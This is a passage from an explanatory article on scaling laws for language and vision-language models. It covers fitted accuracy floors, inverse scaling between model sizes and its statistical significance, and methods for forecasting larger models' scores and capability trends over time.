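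The last group can include questions that some models answer correctly, because the average covers small models and blurry images. A question that only the largest Qwen model got right, at four of the six image sizes, would still average below 20%. In a check on a subset of the cases, using only the quarter of combinations with the most computation, 85% of this group stayed below 20% and 7% reached at least 50%. A stricter definition, which also required the probability of the right answer to stay nearly constant, selected only 8% to 10% of all cases in that subset. The group could also include questions with wrong answer keys.

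The low-accuracy group included 42% of the questions labelled as reasoning and 27% of those labelled as perception. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini label each question by skill and type of scene, then fitted the law to 33 combinations. The table gives the average fitted floor for each skill.

| Skill | Average fitted floor |
|---|---|
| Reading text | 0.1% |
| Identifying objects | 4.4% |
| Judging spatial relations | 21.3% |
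| Reasoning about a scene | 22.8% |
| Counting | 25.0% |
| Recognising attributes, such as colour | 43.2% |

The highest floor for any combination of skill and scene was 78%, for reasoning about aerial and satellite images. The next highest were 58% for spatial relations in images of people or surveillance scenes and 54% for counting in driving scenes. Skill accounted for about 37% of the variation in the floors and scene for 8%, but this ranking is somewhat uncertain because skill came out ahead in only about 82% of repeated analyses on resampled images.

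### A fitted floor is not a limit on future models

The floor is the value that a formula approaches at infinite size, but Zhao and colleagues estimated it from language models with at most 72B parameters. Formulas with very different floors can fit similar data. On MME-RealWorld, the fitted floor is 0.1% for InternVL2.5 and 46% for InternVL3.5, but the two formulas predict fairly similar gains between 1B and 33B, of about 11 and 8 points respectively.

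A floor near zero doesn't mean that larger models will solve the benchmark. With InternVL2.5's exponent of 0.058, the language model would have to be more than 100,000 times larger to halve the size-dependent error. The intervals for the floor are also wide. For Qwen3-VL on TreeBench, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 52%.

The results also depend on which models were tested and how they answered. On average, 30.7% of the questions were in a series' low-accuracy group, but only 18% were in that group for all five series, so one series can often answer questions that another gets wrong. A model with different training, a better encoder or time to reason might answer more of the low-accuracy questions. Zhao and colleagues make no claim about new architectures or sizes beyond those they tested. Their floors show that enlarging these models brought little improvement on some skills, such as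 recognising attributes in aerial images, but can't establish that a future model will fail at them.

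## Does a higher overall score mean the larger model is better at each task?

No, a larger model can score higher overall than a smaller one from the same family and still do worse on particular kinds of question, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. When Saxena and colleagues compared vision-language models subtask by subtask, the larger model did better in about three-quarters of the comparisons. Most of the reversals were small enough to be due to chance, but a few were far too large to be explained that way.

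### How an average hides a decline

Overall accuracy is an average over a benchmark's subtasks, usually weighted by the number of questions in each. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions about charts and 100 jigsaw puzzles, and two models score as follows.

| Subtask | Questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 400 | 60% | 75% |
| Jigsaws | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| Overall | 500 | 64% | 72% |

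The larger model scores 15 points higher than the smaller model on four-fifths of the questions and 20 points lower on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8 points higher.

Overall scores on real benchmarks can hide losses in the same way. On BLINK, the 4B and 32B Qwen3-VL models have almost the same overall score, but the 32B model gets 85 fewer questions right across four of the 14 subtasks and about 90 more right across the other ten.

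### From contest tasks to ordinary benchmarks

Early work on inverse scaling, where larger models do worse on a task, looked for it in text models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, which drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a deliberate mistake such as a typo. Larger models failed at this more often than small ones, which usually managed it. Another task redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new meaning.

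McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the prompt, imitate bad patterns in its training text, solve an easier "distractor" task that resembles the real one, or follow examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely cause, because human checkers agreed with the keys on at least 98% of the questions they sampled from each task.

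Many of these declines did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest has 540B parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to perform the distractor task, while the largest can ignore it, but they did not test this explanation. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

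The contest rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, so it can't show how common this inverse scaling is on ordinary benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 established text tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. The other 28 included cases of inverse scaling, but also tasks with noisy results, sudden jumps or no clear trend.

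The test set-up mattered too. As models grew, scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, went up and down in one research group's results and improved steadily in another's. The two groups used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better scoring methods can reduce such irregularities but don't remove them.

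### Counting the questions that only one model gets right

Saxena and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in standard image benchmarks, without designing questions to provoke it. They gave 29,386 questions from nine benchmark splits to each of 19 models in the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 families. For every pair of models in a family and every subtask, they counted two kinds of "flip":

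- inverse flips, where the smaller model is right and the larger one is wrong
- normal flips, where the larger model is right and the smaller one is wrong

The smaller model's net advantage is the number of inverse flips minus the number of normal flips. A comparison counts as inverse scaling if the subtask has at least 20 questions and the net advantage is at least 5.

In BLINK's Jigsaw subtask, for example, the model must choose which of two pieces fits the missing corner of a picture. On 150 questions, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84.0% and the 30B-A3B model scored 60.0%. The 4B model correctly answered 45 questions that the 30B-A3B model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 9, a net advantage of 36 questions for the 4B model.

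The 30B-A3B model has 3B active parameters, so by that count it is the smaller of the two. But the dense 32B model did almost as badly, at 62.0%. Calculated from the published differences, the 2B model scored 64.7%, the 8B 71.3% and the 235B-A22B 70.7%, so the 4B scored highest of the six.

Across all subtasks, 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%) met the definition. The larger model led by at least 5 questions in 5,000 comparisons, about 13 times as many. Without mixture-of-experts models, the rate was nearly the same, at 193 of 5,550 comparisons (3.5%).

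The rate varied between benchmarks, from 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK to 1.2% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The rate also fell when the size gap was very wide. Saxena and colleagues found 9 cases in 666 comparisons when they compared only the smallest and largest model in each of the three families with more than two sizes.

### How many of the cases could be luck?

If two models are equally good at a subtask, each question that only one of them gets right is like a coin toss. The net advantage is then typically about the square root of the number of such questions. For the Jigsaw pair, the square root of 54 is about 7, and the actual net advantage of 36 is about five times that.

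Most cases are much weaker. Of the 375, 183 have a net advantage of only 5 to 7, and 164 of those are not statistically significant even before any correction. Those 164 have a median of 26 flips, and with that many flips, the smaller of two equally good models would lead by at least 5 about 16% of the time.

Saxena and colleagues calculated a p-value for each case, assuming that the two models were equally good. It was below 0.05 in 133 cases. If all the models in a family were equally good, up to 5% of the 10,434 comparisons, or about 520, would have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. The actual number is lower because larger models usually are better. The count alone is therefore not evidence of inverse scaling, which would have to come from individual cases too extreme to be luck.

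Saxena and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results that pass. Correcting for the 375 cases leaves 54 of them, and correcting for all 10,434 comparisons leaves 16. The second figure is more reliable because the researchers chose the 375 cases from the full set by looking at the same results. With the correction for all 10,434 comparisons, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478.

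Recalculating the p-values from the published flip counts identifies the 16 cases. They cover eight subtasks, but nine of the 16 come from three BLINK subtasks: Jigsaw, Forensic Detection and Multi-view Reasoning. One model that does poorly on a subtask can produce several cases. For example, InternVL3.5 30B-A3B scored lower than four smaller models on Forensic Detection, where the task is to pick the real photograph from four images.

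In six of the 16, the smaller model scored higher but did only about as well as guessing. Guessing would give 25% on Forensic Detection. In a later rerun, InternVL3.5 2B scored 23.5% and the 30B-A3B model scored 2.3%. In Multi-view Reasoning, the model has to say whether a camera is moving left or right, so guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B both scored 51.9% in the rerun, while the 32B model scored 24.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the 32B model often detects the movement but gets the direction backwards. That is a real fault in the larger model, but switching to a smaller one would give answers little better than guesses.

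Jigsaw is different because the 4B model is well above chance. Gemma 3 also has clear cases of a smaller model scoring higher than a larger one. On ScienceQA questions about particle motion and energy, the 12B model scored 95.1% and the 27B scored 51.2%, although there were only 41 questions.

Large drops on small sets of questions can shrink or disappear when there are more questions. On 29 MMMU questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 62.1% at 38B to 27.6% at 241B-A28B. Saxena and colleagues use this subject to illustrate how irregular the trend can be. But MMMU's separate test set has 364 questions on the same subject, and on those no smaller InternVL3.5 model beat a larger one by 5 points or more. In music, the 14B model was 22.9 points behind the 8B on 35 questions but 3.3 points behind on the test set's 334.

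### Reordering the answers

Models can favour an answer because of its position in the list, so Saxena and colleagues reordered the options for six of the eight BLINK cases in their top ten. The smaller model stayed ahead every time, but on Jigsaw, reversing the two options cut the 4B model's net advantage over the 32B from 30 to 9.

They also reran the six cases in the original order on different hardware. The net advantage moved by up to 11 questions in either direction, and 259 of the 375 cases have a net advantage of 10 questions or fewer. The six cases had many flips, so subtasks with fewer flips may vary less between runs. Even so, many of the 259 advantages might disappear or reverse in a second run.

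### What agreement between families adds

Thirteen subtasks had at least one case in three or more families, and Multi-view Reasoning had cases in all four. If each family's affected subtasks were chosen at random from the 222 with enough questions, only about four would appear in three or more families. The overlap suggests that something about the subtasks themselves makes larger models more likely to fail.

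That estimate overstates the evidence, though. Subtasks with many questions, or with questions that models mostly guess at, produce more flips, so chance is more likely to produce a net advantage of 5 on the same subtasks in every family. Families may also share training data or language models. When Saxena and colleagues raised the required net advantage to 10, only four subtasks still recurred in three families, and at 20 none did. Eight subtasks had a case that survived the strict correction, but only Jigsaw had one in two families (Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2).

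Tests by Qwen's developers provide some further support. Saxena and colleagues point out that in these tests, accuracy on the counting benchmark CountBench fell from 88.4% for the 2B model to 84.9% for the 4B model and 80.5% for the 8B model.

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Neither mixture-of-experts designs nor changes of vision encoder can explain all the cases of inverse scaling. Dense models show it at almost the same rate as the full set. It occurred in 4.5% of comparisons between models with the same type of encoder and 2.3% of comparisons between models with different types. The second rate may be lower because models with different encoders also tend to be further apart in size.

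The definition of "larger" explains some cases. Saxena and colleagues repeated the count using only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice as many active parameters as the smaller one. This left 239 cases, or 2.9% of comparisons. The rate was 6.1% among the excluded pairs.

Another possibility is that larger models lose more accuracy when they have to answer without reasoning. When Saxena and colleagues had both models in every case think step by step, the median net advantage fell from 8 to 0. The smaller model still led by at least 5 in 96 cases, and the larger one did in 101. Part of the change came from the smaller models, whose accuracy fell in 251 cases.

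Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers selected cases in which the smaller model had done unusually well, and its lead would tend to shrink in any new test. They did not rerun all 375 cases with the original prompt, which would have shown how large this effect was. 42% of the BLINK cases persisted, compared with 8% of those from the MMMU test set, so reasoning seems to help least with perception.

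Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys account for a minority of the flips. Three of the researchers checked 127 questions that the larger model had got wrong. By majority vote, they judged 84% to be genuine errors and attributed the other 16% to ambiguous questions or wrong keys. But any two imperfect models will make genuine errors on different questions, so these errors don't show that the larger model is worse overall at a subtask.

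Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, tested whether models rely more on prior knowledge than on the image. They used software diagrams in which an arrow shows how two classes relate, for example that "Dog" is a kind of "Animal". They then reversed the arrow, so that the diagram contradicted common sense, and asked the models what relation the diagram showed.

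| Family | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B or 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 21.7% | 32.2% | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 39.1% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

A control test weakens the evidence for strong inverse scaling in the InternVL3.5 results. Cheng and colleagues replaced the class names with initials so that common sense could not mislead the models. The 4B model still read only 12.4% of the arrows correctly and the 8B only 49.2%, and the 2B also failed. Only the 38B read the arrows reasonably well with initials, so it is the only InternVL3.5 model whose low score with meaningful names points to a bias towards common sense.

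Larger Qwen3-VL models were less misled by prior knowledge, at least in simple diagrams. But with three classes and every arrow reversed, the 32B model scored 32.2%, below both the 8B (44.0%) and the 2B (35.1%). The experiment therefore confirms that prior knowledge can mislead these models but doesn't show that the problem generally grows with size.

Saxena and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be more likely to choose plausible wrong options, or that differences in training data may harm particular skills. They did not test either explanation.

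### Long answers from large text models

In text models, some failures seem to come from overly long answers. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models of up to 10B did better on average than models of about 70B and above. The larger models did better on 715.

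Hakim then asked seven models to answer those 115 problems briefly, for instance in under 50 words for maths. The four larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three smaller models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. On the GSM8K maths problems, the smaller models had led by 13 points, but the larger models led by 8 when answers were brief. On BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, asking for brief answers did not narrow the gap.

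The experiment is good evidence that answer length can change which model scores higher, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Hakim chose the problems because smaller models had done better on them, and did not estimate how many such problems would occur by chance. The larger models in the experiment were also unusually susceptible to the effect of answer length, so Hakim treats the improvement as an upper bound.

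Longer reasoning can also lower a single model's accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers added irrelevant maths puzzles to simple counting questions. Anthropic's Claude models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o3 remained nearly perfect. This differs from inverse scaling with model size, but it is another reason to compare models using the prompt and reasoning settings they will have in practice.

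### Choosing between a smaller and a larger model

If there are no test results for a task, the larger model in a family is probably the better choice, especially if it is many times larger. For a narrow task, particularly one that involves comparing several images, it is worth testing both models on a few hundred representative questions.

A lead of less than about twice the square root of the number of flips could easily be luck. With 40 flips, one model should lead by about 13 before the difference is convincing. A surprising reversal found by checking many subtasks needs retesting on new questions, because the most extreme of many results is often partly luck. The winner's score also needs to be clearly above chance. If neither model has a convincing lead, the smaller one is often the sensible choice because it is cheaper to run.

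## Can the line be used to forecast what larger models will do?

The line can give a rough forecast for a moderately larger model in a family whose scores are known, because the developer's methods stay roughly the same while size changes. Its forecasts for a new family are poor because the methods change too. The line is almost useless for the most capable future models, whose developers change size, methods and reasoning time together and often disclose none of them.

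### A larger model in a known family

The simplest forecast fits a line to the scores of a family's smaller models and extends it. Saxena and colleagues published Qwen3-VL scores that can be used to test this method. The table shows forecasts for the 32B model from a straight line and from an S-curve running from 0 to 100%, each fitted to the scores of the 2B, 4B and 8B models. The forecast in the fourth column assumes no improvement over the 8B model.

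| Benchmark | Straight line | S-curve | Same as the 8B | Actual 32B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 91.8% | 86.3% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| MMMU (test set) | 61.2% | 61.1% | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| BLINK | 79.1% | 77.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| MMBench | 96.1% | 93.9% | 89.8% | 91.7% |

The straight line's forecasts are too high on every benchmark, by an average of 8.4 points, and the S-curve's are too high by an average of 5.9. Assuming the 32B model scores the same as the 8B gives an average error of only 3.6 points, even though the 32B is four times the size. A line through the four smaller Qwen3.5 models does even worse, forecasting an impossible 100.2% for the 27B model, which scored 86.5%.

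Both families improved unusually fast between their smaller sizes, so other families may be easier to forecast. But three or four models are too few to tell whether a big early gain is the start of a trend or a single jump.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, get around this by borrowing information from other families. They assume that a model's scores on many benchmarks depend on a few hidden skills, and that each skill follows

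skill = a + b1 log N + b2 log D + b3 (log N × log D)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last term lets the value of extra parameters depend on the amount of training text. Each family has its own a, which measures how efficiently it turns size and data into skill, and which absorbs differences in data quality and post-training. All families share the same b1, b2 and b3. A weighted sum of the skills then goes through an S-curve with its floor at chance level to give the score on each benchmark.

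Only a differs between families, so one small model is enough to estimate it for a family. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 1.5 to the quantity inside the S-curve, with the amount of training text held fixed. On a four-option benchmark, an 8B model that scores 62.5% is halfway between chance and a perfect score, so its quantity is 0. Going to 70B adds 1.5 × log10(70/8), or about 1.41, so the forecast is 85.3%. In a less efficient family whose 8B model scores 47.5%, the forecast for 70B is 72.8%. The two families share a slope but gain different numbers of points because they start at different places on the curve.

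Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using data from 30 model families. For each test family, they supplied only the smallest model's scores and predicted the larger models' scores. *Sloth*'s average errors were similar to or lower than those of simpler methods, such as an S-curve in training compute. On some benchmarks, a version that gave every family the same value of a did about as well, so families apparently differ less in efficiency on those tests.

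An average error doesn't show how wrong a single forecast might be. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to give a prediction interval for each score. It treats a family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how much individual models scatter around their family's curve. The data cover 285 models in 170 families, counting a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families.

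They then withheld models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B but kept smaller models from the same families. Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the actual scores, roughly as expected. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these two don't follow size closely. The width came mainly from scatter among the models rather than from uncertainty in the fitted numbers, so more data of the same kind would narrow the intervals only a little.

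Cai and colleagues also estimated how strongly each skill depends on model size and on data. They measured skill in units of the typical spread between model families.

| Skill | Benchmark that defines it | Effect of log parameters | Effect of log tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.66 | 0.45 |

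By these estimates, enlarging a model without adding training text should improve its common sense about twice as much as its maths. A forecast based on parameter count alone would not account for this difference.

The method's explanation of the scores is less secure than its forecasts. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo and colleagues found that "reasoning", a skill that included the maths benchmarks, depended mainly on size and only slightly on training tokens. Cai and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Sloth*, found that maths depended more on tokens. The two studies group the benchmarks differently, which may explain why they disagree. A method can predict scores well even if the skills it names don't correspond to anything definite inside the models.

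Both methods also assume that every family has the same slopes, which is only roughly true. Gemma 3 gained about twice as much from size on BLINK as two other families. In the worked example, a true slope of 1.2 instead of 1.5 would lower the 70B model's score from 85.3% to 81.7%. Cai and colleagues leave family-specific slopes to future work.

### A model from a new family

If someone knows only the size of a model from a new family, a line pooled across families gives the best available forecast. In the earlier comparison across families, the typical miss was between 6.5 and 21 points on the four benchmarks with fitted lines.

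Training compute is often a better measure of scale than size because it also accounts for the amount of training text. It is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The two models are therefore close together on a plot against compute, even though one is almost nine times the size of the other.

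But compute doesn't capture the quality of the data or the training method, so two model families can get different results from the same amount of compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore use a model's scores on standard benchmarks as the measure of scale. The laws are "observational" because they come from existing models, with no new training runs. The method has five steps.

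1. Collect the scores of many models on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the few weighted sums of scores that best separate the models. Three sums captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.
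3. Check that these sums rise with training compute within each family, following S = θ log C + ν, where C is compute and each family has its own θ and ν. For the first sum, R² was above 0.9.
4. Fit an S-curve that predicts the score on a new task from the three sums, using only weaker models, and apply it to stronger ones.
5. To make the results easier to read, convert each model's predicted ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This resembles capability density, with compute in place of size.

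The R² in the third step is weak evidence for any one family, because most families have only three to five sizes. The stronger evidence is that the pattern recurs across many families, including ones trained mainly on code or on many languages.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weak models to predict those of strong ones. They fitted their curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30 on four tasks that researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks they used a lower compute limit, because many models under the original limit already scored close to 100%. The predictions based on benchmarks were much more accurate than those based on compute.

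They also published their formulas in May 2024, before the next generation of models appeared. Four months later, they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the formulas to suit the new results.

The method also works for closed models, since it needs neither size nor compute. After being fitted to models that did much worse on AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents, it predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do there from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. But those were the only two models in the AgentBench test set, and GPT-4 was the only one in a similar test on a second agent benchmark.

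These are forecasts for new tasks, not for untrained models. As Maia Polo and colleagues point out, the method requires the target model's own benchmark scores, so someone must already have trained and tested it. The method is useful when the new task is expensive to run. Forecasting an untrained model would require its family's θ and ν, which can't be estimated for a new family because it has no trained models. In practice, a developer has to train at least one small model from the family first and then use something like *Sloth*.

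### Do the capability scores measure capability?

Kearns questions whether sums like these measure ability at all. Kearns applied the same technique to the BIG-Bench Hard scores from the curve fits described earlier. The first sum always captured at least 73% of the variation in scores, and in one typical case it had an R² of 0.53 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns concludes that this "general capability" is really a stand-in for size, which goes somewhat too far because size doesn't explain almost half of the variation in the sum in that case.

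In the same thesis, Kearns tested three methods of forecasting scores. Kearns held out one group of questions at a time, fitted each method to the 80% of models that scored lowest on that group, and predicted the scores of the other 20%. Using size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56 on a log-odds scale. The sums that Ruan and colleagues use gave 1.47, and Kearns's own model, which treats size as a cause of skill and allows for measurement error, gave 1.16.

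The sums forecast better than size alone on all 19 groups of questions, so whatever they measure, they contain information that parameter count lacks. Kearns's improvement on the sums is much less certain, because it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64) and shrinks by about two-thirds without the one group about sequences of events. The criticism is therefore a good reason to be wary of names such as "reasoning", but it doesn't undermine the forecasts.

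### Tasks without a smooth trend

The best-known evidence against forecasting comes from Lourie and colleagues, who found that only 39% of 46 text tasks scaled predictably. They plotted scores against loss rather than size, so their result concerns the step from loss to accuracy, which comes after the step from size to loss. They also used a strict standard, counting a task as predictable only if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks that followed an S-curve therefore counted as failures.

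That standard is reasonable because the flat start of an S-curve gives little indication of where the rise will come. Ruan and colleagues partly answer the objection by forecasting such rises from models that scored only slightly above chance. They could do this because they had dozens of models and used information from other benchmarks. Someone with a few models and one benchmark has neither advantage. All 46 tasks come from one earlier study, so 39% isn't an estimate of how often forecasts fail in general.

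Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change how training collections compare. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but one collection looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the choice of text reversed which collection looked better. It is therefore risky to use loss to compare model families trained on different data.

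Two of the same researchers partly answer this in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They accept that scores on individual tasks are hard to forecast, but find that loss follows a predictable curve even in models with only 4 million parameters. The curve appears only after a careful search for the best training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. The researchers found no reliable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. They could see one with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256.

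Small models need such a long search because they are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some apparent failures of scaling may therefore come from poorly tuned small models.

Careful tuning doesn't make distant forecasts reliable, however. Curves fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 268 million well. But curves fitted to different training runs agreed near the data and diverged at larger sizes, because each had a different estimate of the lowest possible loss. In a comparison of two model designs, which one seemed likely to win eventually depended on whether the fit gave them separate lowest possible losses or a shared one. The method is also meant for comparing designs trained on the same text, so it can't show which text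 to use.

### Choosing training data with small models

A developer planning a new family may only need to know which of several options will turn out best. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often results from small models correctly predict which training text will turn out best. They made 25 "recipes" by mixing and filtering well-known text collections in different ways. On each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each size three times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. This produced 1,050 models, all trained on about 100 tokens per parameter.

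For each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the recipe that did better at a small size also did better at 1B parameters, averaged over ten benchmarks and three seeds. Results at 150M parameters matched those at 1B for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Compute grows with the square of model size in this experiment, so each 150M model used about 2% as much compute as a 1B model.

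They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several small sizes and extending it to 1B. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. A curve uses more information, but its slope is hard to estimate from the noisy results of small models, and an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the curve is extended. Ranking at one size avoids that problem as long as the recipes' curves don't cross.

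How well small models predicted the better recipe varied a lot between benchmarks. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. On BoolQ, the reading test, predictions were little better than chance until they were based on partly trained 1B models. Chance differences between runs are part of the difficulty. Even at 1B, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was up to 2 points for some recipes, so two similar recipes could easily swap ranks.

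At sizes below 1B, the researchers cut the second and third runs short, so these runs show less about random variation than complete ones would. More importantly, the target model had only 1B parameters, about seven times as many as the 150M models. The 80% success rate may not hold for a developer who uses a 1B model to choose data for one with a trillion parameters.

### The most capable future models

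Size is even less useful for forecasting how frontier models will perform, because outsiders can only roughly estimate the size of the leading closed models. Training compute is also mostly unknown. The research group Epoch AI lists no compute figure for most closed models and marks several of the figures it gives as speculative.

Those figures suggest that compute alone would be a weak guide anyway. Epoch AI estimates 5.0 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for the open model Kimi K2.5. On Epoch AI's overall capability measure, Grok 4 scored 147.1, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.4. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, but Grok 4 shows no sign of a lead over Kimi K2.5 despite using nearly 90 times as much compute. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later, so it probably benefited from newer methods, the kind of progress the Densing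 Law describes.

Scores also depend on reasoning time, which a plot against parameter count cannot show. The "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models use more computation for each answer. On the same measure, GPT-5 Pro scored 0.5 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points above GPT-5.5, though these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

A benchmark's maximum score also limits what the line can forecast. Cai and colleagues explain that the Open LLM Leaderboard had to replace its original tests with harder ones because models were approaching the top scores. A line fitted to the old tests would be of little use for forecasting larger models, because scores could barely rise further.

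Forecasters therefore tend to plot capability against time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure used above, combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into one score. It estimates both benchmark difficulty and model ability, so it can compare models that took different tests, and forecasters can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. Its points are not percentages, and their spacing depends on the statistical model, so a 10-point gain doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale.

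Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 gives about 160 for late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3. The rate was partly based on models from that period, so this isn't a real forecast. The same calculation gives about 168 for November 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The projection was about 6 points too low, which is more than five months of progress at the earlier rate.

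Progress had sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight trends with curved ones by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. A trend over time includes the effects of new methods without anyone having to measure them, but only while those methods keep arriving at the same pace.

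The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon means the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

Time horizons saturate less easily than accuracy because they have no upper limit, but METR still needs tasks long enough to test the best models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it has had to add longer ones.

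METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Going from 1 to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 270 hours in a year, a tenfold increase to nearly seven working weeks. At a doubling every 4.2 months, they would reach about 200 hours, so a small difference in the assumed rate makes a large difference to the forecast after a year or two.

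### What faster progress in pretraining means for older lines

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that the relationship between model size and loss may also be changing. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Using these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

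Larger models alone are unlikely to explain the acceleration, because under the Hoffmann formula each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by less than the one before. More data would help, but its benefit shrinks in a similar way. The formula was fitted to different text from OpenAI's code, but returns should diminish there too. Better training methods or better-chosen data probably account for much of the acceleration, although the published losses don't show how much came from them and how much from greater compute.

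If so, a line fitted to models from 2022 to 2025 will probably underestimate the accuracy of new models of the same size, at least on tasks where accuracy depends on loss. Its slope may also be wrong, because better methods may not help small and large models equally. The relationship between loss and accuracy might change less, but the experiments that support it kept the training text fixed, while developers change theirs. Faster progress on code also doesn't guarantee faster progress in other areas, such as recalling obscure facts, where models of a given size have improved little.

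Forecasters can reduce the problem by fitting the line only to recent models and by comparing each new release with a prediction made beforehand. Even last year's models may be too old for a developer with a new training method. A few small models trained with that method are a better starting point for a forecast than a line fitted to other companies' models.
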